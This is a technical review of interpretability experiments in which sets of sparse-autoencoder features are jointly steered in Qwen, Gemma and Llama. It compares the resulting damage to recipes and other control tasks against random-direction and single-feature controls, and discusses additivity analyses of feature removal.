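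Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that suppressing any one of the three Qwen features at −500 leaves the control tasks intact. Suppressing all three at −500 keeps the layout of a recipe or instructions but fills it with invented words and codes. One output began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and gave the difficulty as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)". A set of tyre instructions included the line "Clamp Clamp (CUT CLAPD) – Clamp Clamp (CCL)".

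The engine explanation failed differently, repeating phrases such as "high-pressure, and high-pressure". Neither the degeneration detector nor the placeholder detector flagged any of the twelve engine outputs.

The placeholder detector flagged 7 of the 72 outputs: four recipes, two sets of tyre instructions and one introspective answer. The researchers read all seven and found no false alarms. But the rate is much lower than their description of every control task collapsing would suggest. Even among the recipes, the detector flagged only 4 of 12.

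The evidence for a wider collapse comes from the other measures and from reading the outputs. Across all six prompts, the diversity ratio was 0.56, only 11% of outputs counted as intact, and the NLL was 4.4 times normal. These figures suggest that far more than a tenth of the text was damaged, though they don't show how much of it was placeholder text.

The evidence that suppressing a single feature is harmless is also incomplete. The audit gives no diversity ratio for F-phil alone at −500. The closest entry is for F-disc at −500, where the ratio was 0.94 and 90% of outputs were intact. This supports the claim for F-disc, but on a different set of prompts, which were questions about the model's identity.

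The researchers also suppressed each of the three pairs of features at −500, with twelve samples per prompt. Most pairs left the recipes and tyre instructions readable, but every pair broke the engine explanation. The researchers describe these results only in words, without rates.

The results for pairs show that the number of features needed to make a control task fail depends on the task. Two are enough for the engine explanation, but the recipe usually fails only when the third is added. The recipe therefore resembles the toy function min(1, a + b + d), and testing pairs only on recipes would have missed most of the problem.

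The total push also grows as features are added. By the sum-norm formula, the added vector has length 500 for one feature, 701 to 786 for pairs, and 955 for all three. The control tasks therefore fail in order of the total push as well as the number of features. Suppressing any one of the three features alone at −1000, a longer push than that of any pair, also broke the engine explanation.

### Joint amplification in Qwen

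Amplifying all three features at +500 put philosophy words into 32 of the 36 control outputs (89%, 95% confidence interval 75% to 96%), while amplifying F-phil alone at +500 put them into none of 45 (0% to 8%). The joint rate was the same on control tasks such as recipes as on the introspective prompts, so the effect of steering no longer depended on the subject of the prompt.

The text also became very repetitive. The diversity ratio on the control prompts was 0.35 with all three features, compared with 0.92 for F-phil alone, and no joint output counted as intact.

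Measuring an interaction between the features requires the effect of each one alone, and the 0 of 45 is for F-phil only. The gap between it and the 32 of 36 for joint steering therefore doesn't establish a large interaction. There are good reasons to think that F-disc alone has the same effect as the combination. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave twelve outputs from F-disc alone at +500, drawn from the same six prompts, to two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 that were told nothing about the steering. Both described a philosophical framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic". The researchers add that the framing appears in outputs about recipes, engines and flat tyres.

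Steering at +500 with another single feature, 22082, labeled as being about humans creating art, produced at least one word from the full eight-word list in 71 of 72 outputs (98.6%) across all six prompts. At least 35 of the 36 control outputs must therefore have contained one. That is a higher rate than the joint set reached, although the word list is longer. The detector found no degenerate outputs.

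The amplification result is thus good evidence that the joint push spreads philosophical language into unrelated tasks, but weak evidence that the features have to be combined for this to happen. The gap between the joint set and F-phil is also much smaller when amplification is compared at equal push size. The suppression result is stronger evidence that the combination matters, because the researchers tested each of the three features alone in that experiment.

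### Gemma

In Gemma, the researchers compare steering the joint set with steering feature 3997 alone. They use the degeneration detector to score outputs on the control prompts, with 36 outputs per cell.

| Coefficient | Joint set, introspective prompts | Joint set, control prompts | Feature 3997 alone, control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 97.2% | 44.4% | 0% |
| −200 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0% |
| −100 to +100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
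| +200 | 22.2% | 58.3% | 0% |
| +400 | 100% | 100% | 38.9% |

The contrast is clearest at +200, where the joint set's vocabulary dominated the control tasks. One tomato soup recipe was titled "Simple and Delicious Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup", and a set of tyre instructions began "How to Change a Human-Based Person". The diversity ratio on the control prompts was 0.40, and no output counted as intact. Joint steering damaged 58.3% of outputs on the control prompts and 22.2% on the introspective ones, so most of the visible damage at this strength was off-target.

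The comparison of 44.4% with 0% at −400 is weaker than it looks, because the first version of the paper reported 88.9% for feature 3997 alone, not 0%. That version also described a fourth detector rule, which flagged outputs with too few distinct words. The revised version applies only the three rules for short text and loops. Most likely, suppressing feature 3997 alone at −400 made the control outputs very repetitive without producing the exact loops that the revised detector flags.

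Other figures support this reading. On introspective prompts, feature 3997 at −400 had a diversity ratio of 0.36, but the detector flagged only 13.9% of the outputs. The joint set may well do more damage, but feature 3997 probably does considerable damage on its own at that strength. At +200, both versions give 0% for feature 3997 on the control prompts, so that result doesn't depend on the choice of rules.

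These rates also don't show what features 13700 and 11444 would do by themselves. If either one alone damaged recipes at +200, that could explain the joint result without any interaction.

Even if the rate were 0% for each feature alone, a high joint rate would not prove that the features' effects do more than add up, because the detector's thresholds can turn gradual worsening into a jump. Suppose each feature made the model repeat a word two more times than usual. No feature alone would reach the six repetitions that the detector requires, but all three together would, even if their effects only added up. A graded measure for each feature alone, such as the diversity ratio, would help to distinguish added effects from an interaction between features.

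### Llama

Llama gives the weakest result at equal coefficients. Joint suppression at −10 made 20.8% of the control outputs degenerate, compared with 0% for single-feature suppression, but the two 95% confidence intervals meet. This doesn't rule out a real difference, and the direction agrees with the other models, but this comparison alone would not establish the effect.

Llama is the only one of the three models whose SAE was trained on the chat model's own activations. For Qwen and Gemma, some of the damage might come from steering with directions that describe the base model better than the chat model. But Llama also differs from the other two in size, SAE dictionary and the features steered, so we can't attribute its smaller effect to the better match.

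The top-ranked Llama feature, 38565, also shows that off-target effects can occur without incoherence. When it was amplified alone at +10, its typical vocabulary appeared in 80% of recipes, 60% of engine explanations and 50% of tyre instructions. Yet the control outputs were slightly more varied than normal, with a diversity ratio of 1.09, and 83% counted as intact. The degeneration detector flagged none of the 420 outputs across all the coefficients tested for this feature.

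Suppressing the same feature at −10 degraded the outputs more. Over all six prompts, the diversity ratio was 0.86 and only 13% of outputs counted as intact, although none were degenerate. As with Gemma at −400, steering one feature can lower quality somewhat even when the degeneration rate is 0%.

### Limits of the comparison

On Qwen, the evidence for damage from suppression comes from placeholder text, diversity and likelihood, while on Gemma and Llama it comes from the degeneration detector. By that detector, Qwen's joint suppression at −500 looks almost harmless, at 4.2%. Saying that the effect replicates therefore means that joint steering does more damage than single steering in each model by some suitable measure, not that all three models fail in the same way.

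The sign of the steering also differs between models. Qwen produces placeholder text when its features are steered negatively, while Gemma's damage is clearest when they are steered positively. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen identified the sign and strength that reveal the damage from the results, rather than predicting them. This is reasonable in exploratory work, but picking the most striking result from a range of coefficients tends to exaggerate the difference. A new test with the coefficient fixed in advance would estimate the difference more fairly.

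The confidence intervals treat every output as an independent test, although twelve outputs share each prompt. If outputs on the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is smaller. A standard correction divides the number of outputs n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is their correlation. With 36 outputs, twelve per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is about 11. The actual correlation is unknown, but results differed between prompts, with the placeholder detector flagging four recipes and no engine explanations.

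There are only three control tasks, and all of them call for familiar practical knowledge, usually set out in steps or lists. More samples from the same prompts would not show whether joint steering also damages arithmetic, translation or short factual answers. With two features steered, the engine explanation already failed but most recipes did not, so results on other tasks could differ a good deal.

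No human raters scored the outputs. This is a particular weakness here because each automatic measure misses a kind of damage that another catches, and the researchers have to rely on their own reading to find what the measures miss. They have released all the outputs and a script that recomputes the paper's numbers, so others could have people rate the same texts without running the models again.

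The models are also small, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the features come from one kind of behaviour. In Qwen and Gemma, the researchers chose three features that all distinguish introspective answers from practical ones. Features from three unrelated subjects, or features a model uses to write recipes, might combine differently.

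## Controls for the size and the choice of the push

At the same coefficient, the joint push in Qwen is nearly twice as long as a push along one feature. The extra length alone might explain the damage, in which case any vector that long would ruin a recipe. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen test this by replacing the joint push with others of about the same length. Random directions show whether the direction of the push matters. A single feature, pushed about twice as hard, shows whether the damage requires a combination. Other sets of three features show whether it requires this particular combination.

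### What makes two pushes equal

The researchers compare pushes by what they do to the residual stream at the steered layer. At each token they record the norm ratio r, which is the length of the stream after the push divided by its length before, and the cosine between the stream before and after. When two interventions agree on both numbers, they have matched geometry. The two numbers also fix the length of the added vector p relative to the stream h:

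‖p‖² / ‖h‖² = r² + 1 − 2r × cosine

The last column of the table applies this formula to the average norm ratio and cosine, so it is approximate.

| Push | Norm ratio | Cosine | Length relative to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, joint set at −500 | 1.505 | 0.642 | 1.15 |
| Qwen, F-phil alone at −1000 | 1.567 | 0.638 | 1.21 |
| Qwen, random directions at −1000 | 1.580 | 0.641 | 1.21 |
| Qwen, joint set at +500 | 1.56 | 0.68 | 1.15 |
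| Qwen, F-phil alone at +1000 | 1.58 | 0.65 | 1.20 |
| Gemma, joint set at +200 | 1.291 | 0.807 | 0.76 |
| Gemma, joint set at −200 | 1.243 | 0.786 | 0.77 |
| Gemma, random directions at ±345 | 1.244 | 0.810 | 0.73 |

In Qwen the joint push is slightly shorter than the others, so its length cannot explain any extra damage it does. In Gemma it is about 5% longer than the random pushes, which is a small difference compared with the differences in damage.

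### Random directions in Qwen

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew 50 random unit vectors for Qwen, with every direction equally likely, and steered with each at −1000. They generated eight outputs per vector for each of the six prompts, or 2,400 in total. The placeholder detector flagged 6 of them (0.25%), compared with 7 of 72 (9.7%) under joint suppression.

Most of the random pushes left the text readable. When asked for a question that fascinates it, the model named unusual subjects such as "convergence circuits" but wrote coherently about them. In an early run with five directions, 31 of 40 soup recipes mentioned tomato or olive oil and were still structured like recipes.

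With so few flagged outputs, the uncertainty matters. The researchers use Wilson intervals:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of outputs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval contains every true rate for which the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors. The Wilson interval suits rare events better than the usual p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors. If a detector flags 0 of 360 outputs, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certain to be zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.1%.

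The interval for placeholder text is 4.8% to 18.7% under joint suppression and 0.11% to 0.54% under random pushes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen divide the joint rate by the top of the random interval to get a gap of 18 times. Dividing the bottom of the joint interval by the top of the random interval gives a more cautious figure of about 9 times.

The gap widens when false positives are excluded. Of the six flagged outputs from random directions, three contain ordinary expressions in brackets, such as "thermal energy (heat)", and two are repetitive loops. Only one, with the ingredient "Spice Powder (PAPIZ)", looks like placeholder text, and the researchers call it borderline. All seven flagged outputs from the joint push are real cases. Four put invented names or codes into an otherwise intact template, as in "LAVERIAN TOMOATO SOUP (Verran's Method)". Two are tyre instructions with strings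 such as "CBB (CBB) or BCB (BCCB)", and one is a recipe heading in two languages with placeholder quantities.

Six of the seven flagged joint outputs are recipes or tyre instructions, so the pooled 9.7% mostly reflects those two tasks. On the recipe prompt alone, the detector flagged 4 of 12 joint outputs (95% interval 13.8% to 60.9%) and 2 of 400 random ones (0.1% to 1.8%), so the difference holds there too. The detector may have missed some recipes, since the first version of the paper reported the pattern in 10 of the 12.

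The detector's close fit to these codes also favours this result. On the general measures of quality, random pushes do nearly as much damage as the joint set:

| Qwen, all six prompts | Placeholder text | Diversity ratio | Intact outputs | Degenerate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint set at −500 | 9.7% | 0.56 | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| Random directions at −1000 | 0.25% | 0.65 | 13.2% | 8.5% |
| F-phil alone at −1000 | 1.1% | 0.65 | 1.1% | 4.4% |

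A random push of this length reduces Qwen's lexical diversity by about a third and leaves only 13% of outputs intact. The size of the push can therefore account for most of Qwen's general loss of quality. The direction mainly determines whether the model fills its recipes with codes.

### Random directions in Gemma and Llama

The result is stronger on Gemma, where the general degeneration detector also flags far more outputs from the joint set than from random directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Gemma with five random directions at +345, the length of the joint push at +200. Of the 120 outputs on the control prompts, 2 were degenerate (1.7%, interval 0.5% to 5.9%). The joint set produced 21 degenerate outputs out of 36 (58.3%, interval 42.2% to 72.9%).

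Suppression at the same strength shows no such gap. The rates are 5.0% for random directions (6 of 120) and 2.8% for the joint set (1 of 36). The joint set did little visible damage by this measure at −200, so there is little effect to explain. The joint set did much more damage at −400, but that push is twice as long as the random ones.

For Llama, pushes along matched random directions produced no degenerate control outputs, while 20.8% of control outputs were degenerate under joint suppression. The researchers report that the 95% intervals for joint and random pushes do not overlap in any of the three models.

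### How much a random direction tests

A random direction is a weaker control than it may seem, because a random push is spread thinly over thousands of directions while joint suppression is concentrated on a few learned ones. In Qwen's 2,048-dimensional stream, a random unit vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02, with any fixed direction. A random push of 1,000 therefore moves the reading along a given feature by about 22, while joint suppression at −500 moves the reading along each of its three features by at least 540.

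*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a user's mistakes. None of 320 random directions had as large an effect on this behaviour, and their average effect was 26.5% of the vector's. But directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect. Random directions don't test that region, because almost all of them are within a few degrees of perpendicular to the vector. A larger effect than theirs therefore shows that the direction matters, but not that the effect is specific to the chosen direction.

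Luo and colleagues also argue that pushes of equal length can be unequal doses. For a small push of size c along a unit vector v, the average shift in the model's predictions is approximately

κ ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv

where κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and F is a matrix describing how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. Matching lengths fixes c but leaves vᵀFv free. A random direction could be harmless simply because the later layers barely respond to it.

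*SteerCheck* therefore adjusts c separately for each direction until κ on a set of neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11. This would be awkward for joint steering, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen want to measure damage to neutral prompts, and equalising the shift in predictions there would remove part of that damage in advance. Matching by length is reasonable for their purpose, as long as they conclude only that some directions do more damage per unit of length than others.

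### One feature pushed as hard as the set

A single-feature push as long as the joint one is a better comparison for finding out whether the damage needs several features, but it still does not test for an interaction. Suppose that three perpendicular features each lower some measure of quality by s per unit of push, and that their effects simply add up. A push of length L along one feature lowers quality by L·s. A joint push of the same length moves L/√3 along each feature, so it lowers quality by √3·L·s, about 1.7 times as much. With Qwen's sum-norm of 1.91, the factor is 3/1.91, or about 1.6. A joint push can therefore do more damage than a single-feature push of equal length without any interaction, and the difference can be larger if the single feature is one of the weaker ones in the set.

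In Qwen, suppressing F-phil alone at −1000 produced placeholder text in 1 of 90 outputs, compared with 7 of 72 for the joint set. The 95% Wilson intervals, 0.2% to 6.0% and 4.8% to 18.7%, overlap slightly, but the difference is still significant at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p of about 0.02). The test does not account for any correlation between outputs on the same prompt. A real difference is likely, but the evidence is much weaker than in the comparison with random directions.

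The other measures in the table above don't clearly separate the two pushes. The joint set's outputs are somewhat less diverse (0.56 against 0.65), but more of them count as intact. F-phil at −1000 also changes the text, but differently. Asked what fascinates it, the model wrote about how to "balance increased automation with strategic patience", which is bland management prose rather than invented codes.

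F-phil is also only one member of the set. If pushing F-disc or F-wonder alone to −1000 produced placeholder text, the combination would not be necessary to explain it.

Amplification in Qwen gives a clearer difference in how often philosophy words appear. At +1000, F-phil alone put them into 25 of 45 control outputs (55.6%, interval 41.2% to 69.1%), compared with 88.9% for the joint set at +500. F-phil's rate at +500 had been 0%, so most of the gap at equal coefficients came from the length of the push. The remaining ratio is 1.6, the factor that purely additive effects of equal strength would give. A percentage does not rise in proportion to the push, so this agreement may be a coincidence, but it means the ratio is not evidence of an interaction. The loss of diversity on the control prompts was almost the same, with ratios of 0.39 for F-phil and 0.35 for the joint set. A combination is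 also not necessary for this effect, because feature 22082 alone spread similar vocabulary at least as widely with a push of only 500.

For Gemma, no single-feature push exactly matches the joint push's length of 345, but feature 3997 alone at +400 is close, at 16% longer. It made 14 of 36 control outputs degenerate (38.9%, Wilson interval 24.8% to 55.1%), compared with 58.3% for the joint set (42.2% to 72.9%). The two intervals overlap substantially, and the 95% interval for the 19-point difference runs from about −3 to +40 percentage points.

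The extra length of the single push matters because damage from feature 3997 rises steeply, from 0% at +200 to 38.9% at +400. Linear interpolation gives 28% at +345, though the true figure could be lower because the detector uses fixed thresholds. At exactly equal lengths, the joint set's damage rate would therefore probably exceed the single feature's by more than 19 points. Even so, much of the contrast at +200, where the rates were 58.3% for the joint set and 0% for the single feature, comes from comparing a push of 345 with one of 200.

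### The SAE trained on the chat model

Llama matters more to these controls than its weak result at equal coefficients suggests, because its SAE is the only one of the three trained on the chat model itself. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen left the joint and random-direction tests on Llama out of the first version of their paper, where they called them the cleanest way to test whether the findings hold across SAEs with different training data. The revised version includes them.

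The random-direction result also holds for Llama, where joint suppression damages the control tasks but random pushes of the same size do not. The effect therefore does not require an SAE trained on a different model from the one being steered.

The result for a single feature is mixed. Under suppression, the size of the push explains most of the damage. An equally large push on one feature made 12.5% of outputs degenerate, compared with 20.8% for the joint set (equivalent to 3 and 5 outputs in 24), and diversity fell by the same amount in both conditions.

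Under amplification, the diversity ratio was 0.79 for the single feature and 0.42 for the joint set. The single push therefore removed 21% of normal diversity and the joint push 58%, or 2.8 times as much. The expected figure is 1.7 times for three perpendicular features of equal strength whose effects add up. Because the result also comes from a graded measure rather than a detector with a threshold, it is probably the best evidence in Llama that the combination does something extra. The effects could still be additive if another feature in the set is much stronger than the one chosen for the comparison, or if the loss of diversity grows more than proportionally with the size of the push.

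The results from the better-matched SAE support the claim that direction matters, but only partly support the claim that a combination of pushes has a larger effect than a single strong one.

### Unrelated sets of three features

The directions in an SAE's dictionary may be more disruptive than random ones in general, because they point along activity that the model actually produces. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*. They fine-tuned three models on synthetic medical notes containing personal details, and found that pushing against single SAE features seemed to stop the models from reproducing those details. In one Llama-3.1-8B case, pushing against the chosen feature lowered the probability of patients' names much more than equal-sized pushes in random directions did. But of 20 other decoder directions drawn from the same SAE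 and scaled to the same size, 14 had a larger effect than the chosen feature.

The outcome varied widely. In one Gemma-2-9B case all 20 random decoder directions beat the chosen feature, and in another layer of Llama none did. Lee and colleagues measured the probability of personal details under single-feature steering, so their figures don't apply to broken recipes. But they show that a feature can beat random directions and still be unremarkable among the SAE's own features.

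Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran a comparable control on Qwen with triples of features. They fixed the selection rules beforehand. A feature needed an average activation of at least 1 on practical answers and a score close to zero on the scale used to select the original features. This left 71 candidates, from which they drew five triples with no features in common, no pairwise cosine above 0.25 in absolute value, and a sum-norm within 0.03 of the original 1.912. They suppressed each triple at −500 on the same six prompts, generating 72 outputs per triple.

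| Triple | Sum-norm | Placeholder text | Degenerate outputs | Diversity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-phil, F-disc, F-wonder | 1.912 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| 173, 2898, 4306 | 1.922 | 0 of 72 | 27.8% | 0.30 |
| 2168, 4317, 9334 | 1.896 | 0 of 72 | 8.3% | 0.77 |
| 2275, 5354, 32569 | 1.885 | 0 of 72 | 15.3% | 0.69 |
| 4138, 16375, 19547 | 1.928 | 0 of 72 | 54.2% | 1.17 |
| 4398, 6177, 8095 | 1.896 | 0 of 72 | 8.3% | 0.39 |

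None of the 360 outputs from the unrelated triples contained detectable placeholder text. The interval for that rate, 0% to 1.1%, is well below the original triple's 4.8% to 18.7%. On the recipe prompt, placeholder text appeared in 0 of 60 outputs from the unrelated triples and 4 of 12 from the original.

However, the degeneration detector flagged a larger share of outputs for every unrelated triple than for the original. The rates for the unrelated triples ranged from 8.3% to 54.2%, or 82 of 360 outputs (23%) overall, compared with 3 of 72 for the original. The difference is small at the lower end, where 8.3% is only 6 outputs, but the triples at the upper end clearly broke more text. Two of the unrelated triples also reduced diversity more than the original did. The triple with the highest degeneration rate has a diversity ratio above 1, which is another reason not to read that ratio alone.

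Suppressing any three features at this strength therefore seems to break Qwen's text. Suppressing the original three, the philosophy features, does a kind of damage specific to them, keeping the layout of a recipe but replacing its contents with codes. The idea that these three have a special role in keeping text coherent is weaker as a result, because suppressing features with no particular connection to philosophy or introspection can do more harm.

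The unrelated triples could do more damage than three features chosen at random from the whole dictionary, though. The selection rule favours features that are active on practical answers, and the model may use some of them to write recipes. The experiment also suppresses only whole triples, so it doesn't show whether suppressing just one member of each would have done the same damage.

The narrow intervals also don't show that the original triple is unique. They treat each output as a separate observation, but the comparison between triples has only one original and five alternatives. If just one of the six triples happened to produce placeholder text, there would be a one in six chance that it was the original. That chance is higher when the detector looks for the codes that the original triple produced. Estimating how rare this failure is would require many more triples and a detector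 that covers other kinds of nonsense.

### Results for each model and sign

The table shows whether joint steering does more damage than each kind of push of the same size, with the joint figure first. "Not established" means that the evidence does not settle the comparison.

| Model and sign | More damage than random directions? | More damage than one equally large feature push? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, suppression | Yes for placeholder text (9.7% against 0.25%), but not for degeneration (4.2% against 8.5%) | Probably for placeholder text (9.7% against 1.1%), with little difference on other measures |
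| Qwen, amplification | Not established | Yes for philosophy words (88.9% against 55.6%), with almost equal diversity (0.35 against 0.39) |
| Gemma, suppression | No (2.8% against 5.0%) | Not established (2.8% against 0%, with a slightly longer single push) |
| Gemma, amplification | Yes (58.3% against 1.7%) | Likely but not established (58.3% against 38.9%, with a slightly longer single push) |
| Llama, suppression | Yes (20.8% against 0%) | Little if any (20.8% against 12.5%, with equal loss of diversity) |
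| Llama, amplification | Not established | Yes for diversity (0.42 against 0.79) |

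## Experiments that test many combinations of features

To find out whether features interact, an experimenter needs results for the combinations in between, as well as for each feature alone and for all of them together. Three features have eight combinations, counting the one with no steering. With a graded score g for each, the part of the joint effect that no single feature or pair accounts for is

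g(ABC) − g(AB) − g(AC) − g(BC) + g(A) + g(B) + g(C) − g(none)

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested all eight combinations of their three Qwen features at −500, but their paper describes the pairs only in words and doesn't give the scores needed for this formula. The number of combinations doubles with every added feature, so sixteen features have 65,536. The largest experiments therefore test a random sample of combinations and fit a simple formula to the results.

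### Removing subsets of active features

Ma and colleagues remove features instead of steering with them. For each prompt they take the 16 SAE features with the highest activations at one layer and one token position. They then remove a random subset of the 16 by subtracting the contribution aᵢwᵢ of each feature in it. Everything else in the activity stays fixed, including the SAE's error. If S is the set of features they keep, the activity becomes

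h(S) = h − (the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the selected features not in S)

Keeping all 16 reproduces the original activity exactly. The rest of the model then runs from h(S), and the researchers record one number, g(S), such as how much higher the model scores the right next word than a wrong one.

They did this for six tasks in Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which makes 18 settings. The tasks are copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, comparing two numbers, and naming the person who receives something in a sentence such as "John gave a drink to". For each prompt they sampled 384 subsets, fitted two formulas to 256 of them and tested the predictions on the other 128. The larger formula is

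g(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢxᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where xᵢ is 1 if feature i is kept and 0 if it is removed. The first-order formula stops after the single-feature terms and has 17 coefficients. The pairwise formula adds a term for each of the 120 pairs, which brings the total to 137.

### The additivity residual

The first-order additivity residual is the share of the variance in g across subsets that the best first-order formula leaves unexplained. The pairwise residual is the same share for the best pairwise formula. A residual of 0 means the formula predicts g exactly for every subset.

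Suppose there are only two features, A and B, and the four subsets give the results in the table.

| Features kept | g | Best first-order prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| A only | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| B only | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Both | 10 | 9 | +1 |

The four results have a variance of 14 and the first-order formula's average squared error is 1, so the first-order residual is 1/14, or about 0.07. Adding a pairwise term fits all four results exactly and brings the residual to 0. Ma and colleagues prove that when every subset is equally likely, each pair adds its average interaction, squared and divided by 16, to the variance that the first-order formula misses. Here the interaction is 10 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 4, so the pair adds 4²/16 = 1.

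In this example, the residual is only 0.07, even though A alone adds 4, B alone adds 2, and the two together add 10 instead of 6. Squaring the effects makes a moderate interaction look small beside large separate effects.

Squaring also hides the sign of the interaction. The toy functions min(1, a + b) and a × b both have a first-order residual of 1/3, although removing both inputs does superadditive damage in the first and subadditive damage in the second.

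For comparison, if a recipe with three features fails only when all three are removed, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the first-order residual is 4/7 (0.57) and the pairwise residual is 1/7 (0.14).

### Removal is mostly additive

The measured residuals are far below 0.57, with medians over prompts ranging from 0.015, for naming the recipient in Mistral, to 0.082, for choosing a pronoun in Llama. Adding up the separate effects therefore explains more than 90% of the variance in all 18 settings. The comparison with the recipe is loose, because g here is a graded preference at a single next word and the recipe is a long text that either works or doesn't.

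Sampling subsets evenly also limits what the residual can detect. A typical subset removes about half of the 16 features. A failure that happens only when three particular features are missing would show up in one subset out of eight, often enough to measure. But one that requires all 16 to be missing would show up in one of the 65,536 subsets, so a sample of 384 would almost certainly miss it.

The pairwise formula predicted better in every setting, raising the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the test subsets from 0.978 to 0.996. A control formula with 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms in place of the pairs did worse in all 18 settings, so the gain is not just due to extra coefficients. The pairs account for more than 60% of what the first-order formula misses in most settings, but only 28% for number comparison in Gemma.

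The effects of smaller interventions were more additive. When Ma and colleagues subtracted half of each contribution, the first-order residual fell in eight of the nine settings they tried. The Taylor expansion predicts this drop. The residual is computed from squares, so halving small interventions should cut it to about a quarter.

The residual also depends on which layer the features are in. At the earliest layers tested, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.32. It fell between the earliest and the latest layer in eight of nine comparisons, but for name copying in Llama it rose from 0.20 to 0.26. A vector changed at an early layer passes through more nonlinear steps, which probably explains part of the trend. The low residuals in the 18 main settings come from layers about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through each model, roughly where Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer.

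The effects of larger feature sets were less additive. In Gemma-3-1B, going from 6 features to 20 raised the residual from 0.046 to 0.087 for number comparison and from 0.021 to 0.032 for name copying.

Reconstruction quality did not predict additivity when Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3-1B. First-order predictions were more likely to have the wrong sign on prompts with a higher residual (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.43), but reconstruction error was almost unrelated to these sign errors.

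### SAE directions against rotated ones

Any 16 vectors that add up to the same activity might combine just as simply, in which case the low residuals would have nothing to do with the SAE. To test this, Ma and colleagues split the total contribution of the 16 features into 16 different vectors. If the columns of D are the original contributions, the new ones are the columns of DQ, where Q is a random rotation that leaves the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged, so the new vectors span the same space and have the same sum.

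The SAE contributions had a lower median residual than the rotated ones in all 18 settings. In Mistral, the gap was wide for verb agreement (0.022 against 0.120) and very small for number comparison (0.0646 against 0.0656).

This result supports treating SAE features as useful units, but there is a complication that follows from the algebra of the rotation. Removing some of the rotated vectors leaves each original feature at some fraction xᵢ of its natural activation. Because Q preserves both lengths and the sum of the entries, these fractions must satisfy

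Σ xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) = 0

If every fraction were between 0 and 1, no term could be negative, so every fraction would have to be exactly 0 or 1. If any fraction has another value, at least one feature ends up below zero or above its natural activation. Rotated removals therefore nearly always push some feature outside that range, while removals of SAE features never do. The higher residuals of the rotated vectors may come partly from leaving the range, which strong steering also does.

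### Adding sixteen steering directions

Ma and colleagues also ran one experiment that adds directions. They used 16 directions for Llama-3.1-8B from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025), which selects features whose activations correlate with correct answers. These directions were selected for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Ma and colleagues kept the published coefficients and ran 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations on 100 questions from each of 14 subjects. They fitted the formulas on half of the combinations they ran and tested them on the other half.

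| | Removing 16 active features | Adding 16 steering directions |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the intervention | one layer, one token position | one direction in each of 16 layers, from 12 to 30 |
| Measured outcome | graded score for the next word | share of questions answered correctly |
| First-order residual | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Pairwise residual | about 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Rank correlation, first-order | 0.98 | 0.59 |
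| Rank correlation, pairwise | 0.996 | 0.78 |

The results differ widely by subject. The first-order residual was 0.22 for engineering, 0.91 for physics and 0.92 for chemistry. Pairwise terms cut the chemistry residual to 0.57, but they made the predictions worse in five of the 14 subjects, including law, where the residual rose from 0.77 to 0.93.

The residual couldn't rise in this way with the best possible formulas, so the increase must come from fitting. Estimating 137 coefficients from 512 results adds error. By the usual regression formula, if pairs explained nothing, the extra coefficients would raise the residual on new combinations by about 30%. The overall figure of 0.39 therefore probably overstates how much depends on interactions beyond pairs. The values are also imprecise. A check with fewer combinations gave a first-order residual of 0.78 for the same 16 directions, compared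 with 0.64 in the main experiment. In that check, the residual rose unevenly from 0.26 for six directions to 0.79 for twenty.

### Why a residual of 0.64 is not evidence of damage

There are several reasons not to take 0.64 as a measurement of the problem that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found, even though it is close to the 0.57 of the imaginary recipe.

Each of the 16 directions is added at a different layer. A vector added at layer 12 changes the input of every later layer, including those where other directions are added, so the sum-norm of the 16 vectors doesn't give the size of the joint intervention at any one point. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add all their directions to the same vector at the same layer, so the amount of interaction in one design is little help in predicting the amount in the other.

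Accuracy is also a poor scale for testing whether effects add, because it has a threshold, like the degeneration detector. Suppose the right answer scores 1.5 points below the model's favourite, and each of two directions raises the right answer's score by 1. If these effects add, using both directions corrects the model's answer, although neither does so alone. The removal experiments use graded scores, so some of the gap between 0.08 and 0.64 may come from how the outcome is measured.

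Because the first-order residual is a share of the variance, it can be large even when steering barely changes accuracy. If two directions each raise accuracy from 40.0% to 40.1%, and together leave it at 40.0%, the residual is 1, its maximum. Effects are likely to be small here, since Cho and colleagues found that steering Gemma-2-2B with one feature per layer moved its MMLU-Pro score only from 30.4% to 30.9%. For Llama, only 5 of the 31 features they selected for this test passed a check that steering with them improves accuracy, so most of the 16 directions probably do little to improve accuracy on their own.

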